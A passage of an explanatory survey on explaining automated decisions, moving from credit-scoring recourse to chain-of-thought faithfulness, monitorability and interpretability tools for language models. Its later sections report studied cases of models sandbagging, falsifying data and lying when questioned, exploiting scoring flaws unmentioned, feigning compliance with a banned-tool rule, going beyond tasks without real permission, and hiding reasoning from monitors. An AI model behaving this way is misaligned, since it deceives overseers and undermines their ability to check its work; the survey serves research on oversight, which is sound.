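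DiCE starts its search from random points, so different runs may give different answers. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, gave it 1 out of 5 for stability and 5 for naming only inputs that influence the output. They based their scores on a reading of the literature and ran no tests. But a counterfactual shows only a small part of the model's behaviour. A lender that shows Ana one row of the table has chosen which part of its policy she sees, much as it could choose a baseline.

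### From explanation to recourse

Recourse is a change that the affected person can make to get a different decision. Ana cannot now make the payment she missed. The fourth row of the table gives her a reason to check the lender's records, but it offers recourse only if the records are wrong or the lender disregards old lapses.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned this into a search for the easiest action a that flips the decision, chosen from a set A(x) of actions open to a person with inputs x. The set can exclude impossible changes, such as a decrease in age or a fractional number of credit cards. For models that add up weighted inputs, their program either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. An ordinary counterfactual search can't prove this, because it may fail to find a change that exists.

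Ustun and colleagues then audited credit models. Using data on 30,000 card holders, they varied a setting that makes a model use fewer inputs. Changing it hardly affected accuracy, but the models with fewer inputs left some people with no recourse, because one input recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Recording only recent defaults would restore recourse. In another test, they trained a model on data that excluded everyone under 35. The median young adult then had to move some input by at least 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

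Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that feature attribution is a poor guide to recourse. They trained a simple statistical model on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, and listed the four inputs with the largest attributions for each person the model refused. In 77.3 per cent of the SHAP lists and 92.7 per cent of the LIME lists, no listed input could have reversed the decision on its own. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because 36.8 per cent of the refused applicants had to change several inputs together and 22.2 per cent had no recourse. The other 41.0 per cent could have succeeded by changing one input, but the SHAP lists included such an input for only 22.7 per cent of all refused applicants. Removing the inputs that nobody can change raised this only to 29.7 per cent.

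Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each input by the share of its possible changes that would flip the decision. They would not give a list of these scored inputs to people whom no single change could help. The list still doesn't show how far to change an input or in which direction. One applicant in another credit dataset was using 99 per cent of her available credit. A more complicated model would have approved her at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got the loan only by earning at least 581 less. A developer who saw either case should probably fix the model before advising anyone.

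Inputs also affect one another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a bank that lends when salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The nearest counterfactual is $5,000 more in savings. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough to qualify. By their measure, getting the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000 directly.

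Ana's case shows the same effect. Her debts are 17,500, half of her income. The row with an income of 50,000 keeps the ratio at 50, which would require her to borrow another 7,500. If her debts stayed the same, an income of 43,750 would bring the ratio down to 40, remove the joint penalty and give her 63.75 points. Advice taken straight from the table would have set her target income more than 6,000 too high.

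Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions and calculate how each one affects the other inputs. For 50 people in a German credit dataset, the older approach recommended actions that took on average 39 per cent more effort than theirs for one kind of model and 65 per cent more for another. These figures assume that the researchers' causal model is correct, and nobody has a reliable causal model for most real inputs. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they are hard to build and because a clerical error in one field does not alter the others. Holding the other inputs constant for that second reason makes sense when Ana is checking her file for mistakes, but not when she is deciding what to do next.

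### Advice that expires

Ana may need a year to reduce her debts, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. The nearest counterfactual is especially likely to stop working because it only just qualifies for approval. If the lender raised its pass mark from 60 to 61, every successful row in the table would fail.

Robust methods look for changes that would survive such an update. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for changes that hold across an approximation of all the models that fit the data about equally well. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) report in *Robust to Which Model Change?* that whether a robust method works depends on the kind of update. They tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones against eight kinds of model change. Slight random shifts in a network's weights altered 0.95 per cent of its predictions, while retraining on a resampled version of the data altered 4.9 per cent.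 One method, APΔS, has a statistical guarantee against small shifts in the weights, which lenders have little reason to worry about. On a breast cancer dataset, 94 per cent of its counterfactuals survived such shifts, in line with the guarantee, but only 11 per cent survived retraining from a different random starting point.

The RobX method kept at least 99.4 per cent of its counterfactuals valid under every kind of model change, but those counterfactuals required larger changes to the input. Its most cautious setting always produced more distant counterfactuals than any other method. Only one of the four datasets concerned lending, so the exact rates may not carry over to other credit models.

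In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) object to placing the burden of this safety on applicants. They prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, more durable advice must steer people towards regions where favourable outcomes dominate the data. Those regions usually reflect what the majority does. In experiments on 36 datasets, advice that survived more updates generally came with larger differences between groups in the burden of rejection and recourse.

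Their alternative is for the lender to train several equally good models and pick one that keeps its advice valid. If a recommended change has probability p of remaining valid under one randomly chosen new model, and the lender trains k such models, the probability that it remains valid under at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.6 and three models, this is 0.936. But the formula covers one applicant at a time, and the lender has to pick a single model for everyone. When Ganesh and colleagues picked the model that kept the most advice valid, the gains were largest where the share of advice remaining valid had been moderate, and small where it had been close to zero. A lender could also honour its written advice for a fixed period, whatever the new model's output.

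Recourse advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer's model that favours applicants with a software degree or a busy record of published code. If rejected applicants are told to publish more code, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. The activity then stops predicting skill, and the next model no longer uses it. A degree still predicts skill because studying makes people better programmers. König and colleagues show that advice can become invalid in this way when it targets, or depends on, a symptom of the quality that the model predicts. Karimi's method doesn't prevent this, since it accounts for effects between inputs but still selects actions only to improve the score. König and colleagues recommend advising people to act only on causes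 of the real outcome. For Ana, that would favour paying off debt over moving it into a relative's name.

### Editing the evidence and rerunning a language model

A language model's input is text, not a set of adjustable numbers such as a debt ratio. The model picks each next word partly at random, so the same text can lead to different actions, and a single run with edited text proves little. The equivalent of a counterfactual explanation is to edit one piece of evidence in the context (the text the model works from) and then resample, which means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point to see how often it acts the same way.

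Say an AI agent refuses a customer's refund, and her file contains a note that she has already returned three items this year. An investigator reruns the agent 100 times with the original file, and it refuses 80 times. He then changes the note to say that she has returned nothing, and it refuses 30 times out of 100. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.12

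or about 12 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many runs. If he tries dozens of edits, a few will appear to matter by chance, so he should repeat the promising ones with fresh runs.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Thought Branches*. They gave a model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B, and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. A gap of 10 points can arise by chance with so few runs, so the hint may have had less effect on some of those questions than it appeared to. They also asked a model whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé.

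The investigator also has to decide where the reruns begin. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that didn't mention it. They added longer and longer portions of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there. The longer the portion, the more often the model tended to give the hinted answer. Evidence can therefore keep influencing a decision through the text written after it, even after someone deletes the evidence. If the refund agent summarised the customer's file at step 3 and refused at step 20, editing the file and rerunning only step 20 would miss the file's influence through the summary. Rerunning from step 3 would carry the edit through to the summary, just as raising Ana's income also lowers her debt ratio.

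An edit may also look artificial. In test scenarios where a model could threaten to expose private information, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning. Handwritten sentences had an average effect close to zero. Sentences the model had produced when resampled at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the behaviour entirely. These edits changed the model's reasoning rather than its evidence, but an implausible customer note could also have little effect, or lead the model to treat the case as a test. It is safer to borrow a note from another real file, try several wordings, and include a control edit that changes something irrelevant.

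*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to find the sentences that steer the rest of a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues then found that a model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, which can make an important step look unimportant. They therefore also counted how many rounds of resampling it took to keep the idea out.

A decision may have several causes, each enough on its own. If the customer also missed the deadline for returns, the agent might refuse her 80 times out of 100 with or without the note. An investigator who changed only one item at a time could then wrongly conclude that neither the note nor the deadline mattered. The investigator also has to change them together, and each additional item doubles the number of combinations.

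Even a large, clean difference describes a tendency and doesn't show what happened in the original run. If the rates in the refund example are exact, the agent refuses in 80 of 100 runs with the note and in 30 of 100 without it. At most 30 of the 80 refusals would therefore have happened without the note. At least 10 would have, because the agent approves in only 20 runs with the note, so at most 20 of the 30 refusals without it could have been approvals with it. So 50 to 70 of the 80 refusals depended on the note, but the reruns can't show whether the customer's own refusal was one of them.

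## Explanations in a language model's own words

Reruns show how often a note in the file leads the refund agent to refuse, but not why it refused this particular customer. Unlike a credit-scoring model, a language model also writes about its decisions. The agent's log may contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Its letter to the customer gives a reason for the refusal, and if a supervisor asks about the refusal a week later, the agent will write another explanation.

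The chain of thought can influence a decision as well as report the reasons for it. For example, a sentence about a missed deadline can push the model towards refusing. But every word also depends on calculations inside the network that don't appear in the text, and these can use the customer's surname without the reasoning mentioning it. The people running the agent may not see the reasoning, since developers often show only a summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model, which was released in September 2026, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

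A model's rationale gives the supposed grounds for its decision, and anyone with the file can check facts it cites, such as whether a deadline had passed. But the rationale may still leave out what produced the decision. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a test in which a rigged code tool gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the result 492. The model had worked out the correct figure itself and answered 491, but didn't mention the discrepancy. A user could easily have assumed that the answer came from the tool.

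### Questions after the event

To answer the supervisor, the agent runs again on the transcript with her question added. It may use information that remains from how it actually reached the refusal, or it may infer a plausible reason from the transcript, as another reader would. One way to tell these apart is to give the same transcript to a different model and ask why the agent refused. If both give the same explanation, the agent's adds little to what any reader could have guessed.

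Asking an agent whether it thought it was in a test can also suggest that answer to it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also worries a model may answer dishonestly for strategic reasons. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, observed similar behavior in Astra. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When questioned afterward, it sometimes repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

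Questions are more useful when their answers can be tested. The supervisor could ask whether the agent would still have refused without the note about three earlier returns. If the agent says the note made no difference, the earlier reruns show that it is wrong about how it usually behaves. Asking several fresh copies of the agent is a weaker check, because they share the same weights and can all give the same wrong answer.

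### The hint test

The hint test creates cases where researchers already know what caused a model's answer, so they can check whether its reasoning includes that cause. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, like the professor's remark in the previous section. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then count how often the reasoning includes the cue as a reason for the answer.

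Some switches would have happened by chance. A simple correction is

Share acknowledged = m / (s − r / (k − 2))

Here s is the number of switches to the hinted answer, m is the number of those that come with an acknowledgement, r is the number of switches to any other answer, and k is the number of options. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 300 four-option questions and to one of the two remaining options on 40. Each remaining option gets an average of 20 chance switches, so about 20 of the 300 switches to the hinted answer were probably chance too, which leaves 280. If the reasoning acknowledges the cue in 70 cases, the share is 70 / 280, or 25 per cent. The correction assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options and never come with an acknowledgement.

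Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 13 sets of reasoning questions, with cues that pointed to a particular answer. Some prompts contained worked examples whose correct answer was always A, and in others the user suggested an answer. The cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. Only one of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the cue.

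Those models reasoned step by step only because the prompt told them to. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to do it through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), using six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the amount of detail was not evidence that an explanation was complete.

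The same study also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

Hint tests cover only the kinds of cue that someone thought to plant, and most use exam questions, where a model has little need to write anything down. A model could also get a perfect score by mentioning every cue, including those it did not use. A good test therefore needs some cases in which the cue did not change the answer, to check whether a reader can tell from the model's explanation which cues did.

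### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI assessed Astra with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025, which include such cases. A monitor, meaning a separate model that reads another model's inputs, outputs or reasoning and raises alerts, has to judge whether a planted cue influenced the answer. Other tests in the set ask it which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score, written g-mean², is

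g-mean² = share of real cases spotted × share of clean cases left alone

Monitorability is how well someone can work out what a model did from the text it leaves. One score for it multiplies the share of real cases a monitor flags by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags 60 per cent of the real cases and clears 90 per cent of the others scores 0.54. One that flips a coin averages 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so it is not the same as faithfulness.

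Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none, so the gap narrowed when the comparison used longer reasoning. It remained on two tests, one of which used health questions with a patient's opinion as the cue. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as in 2023.

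Yet Astra's final answers cited the cue more often than Sol's did, both on the same health questions and on a set of science questions. Anyone who read only the chain of thought would have missed these acknowledgements. But a monitor that read everything still generally did worse on Astra. A higher score does not always mean a more open model. In one test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored higher with monitors that read only its actions and answers because it hid the leak less skilfully.

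Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute measured the length of competition mathematics problems that each model solves half the time when it must answer immediately. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol, although the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model like Astra may need no written reasoning for a decision as simple as a refund, so a blank or perfunctory chain of thought is weak evidence of how much the model considered.

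Other tests measured how far users can control the form or content of the reasoning, for instance by banning certain words. When chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. In one example, the user told Astra to think about anything except the question. Its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered correctly. The example shows that a fluent chain of thought can have nothing to do with the answer. However, the question was one of fact, which a model can often answer from memory, and following an instruction is different from hiding something unprompted.

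In a further test, researchers told Astra to attack a planted target. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when the researchers didn't mention a monitor. It missed some when they told Astra about it, even though they didn't ask Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, readings of the model's internal activity linked a belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. The 43 per cent figure does not measure how often Mythos 5.2 left such a belief unstated. *Claude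 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model also voiced suspicions of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates in the card how the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The card's update to Anthropic's case that its models are safe is more directly relevant to unwritten reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the first claim in that case, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card finds these capabilities stronger in Mythos 5.2 than before, but not strong enough to invalidate the argument. This judgement describes a trend and doesn't measure how often the model leaves out its reasons.

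An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, provides a clearer single case. Its instructions banned macros and Python scripts, but it used Python and left a marker in its code suggesting that it had complied. The Decoder reports that the model's written reasoning contained nothing about a checker, while a tool that translates the network's internal activity into words produced phrases about deceiving one. Such translations can invent details, but the Python and the marker are visible in the code.

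### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back, just as a person needs paper for long division. The more a task depends on these notes, the harder it is for the model to leave its reasoning out of them.

OpenAI tested this by giving models a programming job and a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside it. The problems were hard enough that Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve one. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions, and was told to look for unrelated mathematics, detected the extra work every time. Real investigators seldom know so exactly what to look for. Still, the result suggests that hiding is mainly a problem for decisions that take little reasoning,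 which include many refusals of refunds and loans.

Reasoning text has also exposed faults that the answers alone would not have revealed. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research recorded a model that listed all ten correct answers to a test in its chain of thought, then submitted only five, two of which it had deliberately made wrong. From the submission alone, the model would have looked less able than it was. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before going beyond its task. It sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised them as automated. Without that text, an investigator might have attributed the breach to a misunderstanding.

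A model's written reasoning can also affect what it does. Covert actions became more common when the OpenAI and Apollo researchers removed remarks about being tested from models' reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some good behaviour in tests may therefore depend on the model suspecting that it is being tested.

An incriminating sentence in a chain of thought does not always show that the model misbehaved, because it may describe an option that the model considered and rejected. In OpenAI's coding tests, monitors wrongly flagged GPT-5.6 Sol because its reasoning contained tricks that it had tried and then reversed. Chains of thought are also becoming harder to read. The AI Security Institute found that Astra wrote in a more compressed style than its predecessors and used more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

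### What training can do to the text

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If developers penalise a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. A grader that reads only the reasoning can't distinguish the two, so training may produce either.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and mentions the cheating in its reasoning in 80 of them. After developers train against such mentions, only 8 of 1,000 runs contain one. The model may now cheat in only 10 runs and still mention it 80 per cent of the time, or it may cheat in 100 runs as before and mention it 8 per cent of the time. Counting mentions can't distinguish these cases, so the developers need a way to detect cheating that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as inspecting the finished work. In the second case,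 the training has also made the model's reasoning less reliable as evidence in later investigations.

Training can also put indirect pressure on a model's reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give tactful answers may also make its reasoning more guarded. Rewarding speed may shorten the reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet Astra became better able to control that text during reinforcement learning. This control increased along with Astra's ability to do more without writing, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. Leaving the reasoning ungraded is a sensible precaution, but Astra's results suggest that it isn't enough.

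The evidence that direct pressure harmed Anthropic's models is suggestive at most. Natural 20's *Anthropic used the forbidden technique to train Mythos* highlights a test in which models continued a task that already contained small acts of sabotage against research. The "forbidden technique" is training on the reasoning text. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an early version of Mythos Preview carried on with the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, against 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos carried on, its outputs were unfaithful to its reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

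That is a large difference, but the models differ in far more than how Anthropic treated their reasoning. The 65 per cent figure also measures mismatches between two visible texts, the reasoning and the output, and in some of those cases the reasoning may have been more candid. An investigator with access to both could have noticed the mismatch, but a customer who saw only the output could not.

### What an investigator can infer

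Suppose the refund agent wrote that the customer had already returned three items. The investigator can infer that the agent had read the note, and that the note is a likely cause of the refusal and worth testing. To claim more, he needs the reruns described in the previous section, with the note edited and the agent restarted from before it wrote that sentence. If refusals become much rarer, the reruns support the stated reason with evidence beyond the agent's own words. If refusals hardly change, the sentence may have been a justification for a refusal the agent would have made anyway, or the missed deadline may have been enough by itself to cause the refusal.

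Silence is much weaker evidence. Say the investigator suspects that the customer's surname affects one refusal in five, and that the agent would mention such an influence a quarter of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and never when there was none. If the reasoning for a refusal doesn't mention the surname, the chance that it played a part is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 0.16

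Reading the reasoning has lowered his estimate only from 20 to 16 per cent. An agent is probably less likely to acknowledge prejudice than to acknowledge a professor's hint, and if so, his estimate should hardly change. He would learn far more by swapping the surname and rerunning the agent.

Statements of fact are easier to check. If the agent wrote that company policy requires a refusal after 30 days, he can look up the policy and the delivery date, and if either is wrong, the customer has grounds for an appeal whatever caused the refusal. Checking a claim about motive, such as that the agent treated the customer like anyone else, requires comparisons with other customers or evidence from inside the network. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly concludes that auditors of its own model need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

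## Explanations from a model's internal activity

While the refund agent reads a customer's file, every layer of the network computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record them. Activations might reveal an influence that the agent left out of its reasoning, such as the customer's surname, but they weren't designed for people to read. Methods for interpreting them range from detectors for a single concept to language models that describe activations in ordinary sentences.

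### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether a concept is present. To build one, a researcher collects texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer. She then fits the weights w and the constant b in

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w · h is their weighted sum, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present.

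The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls probes the dumbest possible technique, and subtracting averages is an even simpler way to build one. Suppose the refund agent had only three activations, which average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) on files that mention earlier returns and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) on files that don't. The probe uses the difference, (0.6, 0, 0.3), as its weights. Files that mention returns then score 0.66 on average and other files 0.21, so the researcher can put the threshold halfway, at 0.435. A new file with activations (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60, so the probe classifies it as mentioning returns. The researcher should check the probe on new files, preferably from another shop, because it may be detecting something else that the first set of files had in common.

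A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model used it. The agent needs the surname to address its letter, so a probe could probably recover the surname whether or not it affected the refusal. To test for an effect, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, or subtracting one, and letting the model continue. This is similar to editing the customer's file and rerunning the agent, except that the researcher changes the activations instead of the file.

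*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how steering partly repaired a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction that represented being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the direction was just the difference in activations between two prompts.

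Probes need very little computation, so companies can use them on live traffic. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's probes use all layers, cover both the user's message and the answer, and are used to look for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Google DeepMind's use one middle layer, cover only the user's message and are used to look for cyberattacks. Known tricks for getting around safeguards still succeeded more than 1 per cent of the time against every method Google DeepMind tried.

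Both systems monitor for misuse by people. Detecting misbehaviour by the model itself is a newer use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and that probes can detect it in real time. However, *Rogue AI Agents* describes probes that did worse on larger models and harder tasks, so a developer who relies on probes has to test them again on each new model.

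### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept that someone chose in advance, while a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, learns a list of concepts from the activations without labels. Interpreting neurons one at a time seemed hopeless to many researchers, because a concept may correspond to a combination of neurons. *God Help Us* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. Using only pairs, 10,000 neurons could represent almost 50 million concepts.

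The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, known as a feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the activation h. Training minimises

‖h − (b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with every fᵢ ≥ 0

The first part penalises a poor copy of the activation. The second pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features remain for each token. The features come without names, so a person or another model looks at the passages in which a feature is strongest and guesses what they have in common. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the company used this method in October 2023 to extract a large number of interpretable features from a single-layer language model.

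The copying error is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether the features' names are right. *God Help Us* reports that a feature labelled "God" could also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or text with no logical connection to religion, and that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and think they learned little from reducing the copying error and more from testing predictions that could fail. For example, they expected a probe built from a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't.

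Sparse autoencoders helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, including features that track whether a model has learned any facts about a person or thing. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend them for open-ended searches. Someone who already has a question, such as whether the surname matters, will usually do better by collecting examples and training a probe.

Recent work has questioned the need for a dictionary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons in large modern models have one central concept. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, had one main function. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important update but thinks some of the excitement was excessive. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to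 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata's finding holds up, models will be easier to explore, but labelled data still seem to give better results when the target is known.

### Attribution graphs

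An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's representations led to one another and to a single output, whereas a list of features shows only what the model represents at one point. To make the graph, a researcher supplies one prompt, the output to be explained and a dictionary of features. Each node is a feature at a particular token, and each arrow is an estimate of how much one feature raised or lowered another feature or the output. The estimates use slopes, as integrated gradients do. If a feature has a strength of 2 and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit of it, the arrow between them has a value of about 1.

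Such a graph helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 answered 491 when a rigged tool had returned 492. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, before it used the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own earlier figure and the tool's result, but more strongly on its own. The model therefore had not overlooked the tool's result, which would have been the simplest innocent explanation, but this doesn't explain why it didn't mention the discrepancy.

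To check a graph, the researcher changes a feature and sees whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The graph can't include anything that the dictionary lacks. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* introduced the approach and applied it to ten behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that the method captures only part of what happens inside the model. Each graph also covers only one output, so explaining an agent's refusal after dozens of steps would require many graphs, or a good guess about which step mattered.

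### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, went further and trained a language model to describe activations in words. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If the description leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be wrong. Training minimises the average squared error

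L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's description of it and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. To make the error easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the share of variance explained:

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so converting the activations to words and back lost between a fifth and two fifths of the variation.

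At first the verbaliser produces nonsense, because its earlier training never included an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to smaller errors, and trained the reconstructor on the same descriptions.

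The error measure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle invent a private code. In early experiments that skipped the practice summaries, some runs did produce garbled text while the score went up. To check the finished system for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

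The descriptions still contain many false details. When the model was working on a short poem about a rabbit, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, so more training may not fix this.

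An invented motive is harder to catch than an invented quotation, which a researcher can check against the text. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer a plausible motive from a hint in the activation, much as the refund agent could invent one when its supervisor asks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate, reasonably, that the verbaliser will invent motives less often than a model questioned directly, because it sees a single activation and no leading question.

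#### Testing descriptions by editing them

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. At the end of the line, before the model had written any more, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction for steering:

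h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the steering strength. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Pushing a model towards "mouse" might make it write about mice for reasons unrelated to planning. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. It then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push, even though the edit hadn't added the word "odd" or any number. This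 is better evidence that the description had captured a cause of the answer. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment didn't appear to work through Anthropic's public service.

#### Suspicion of tests and hidden motives

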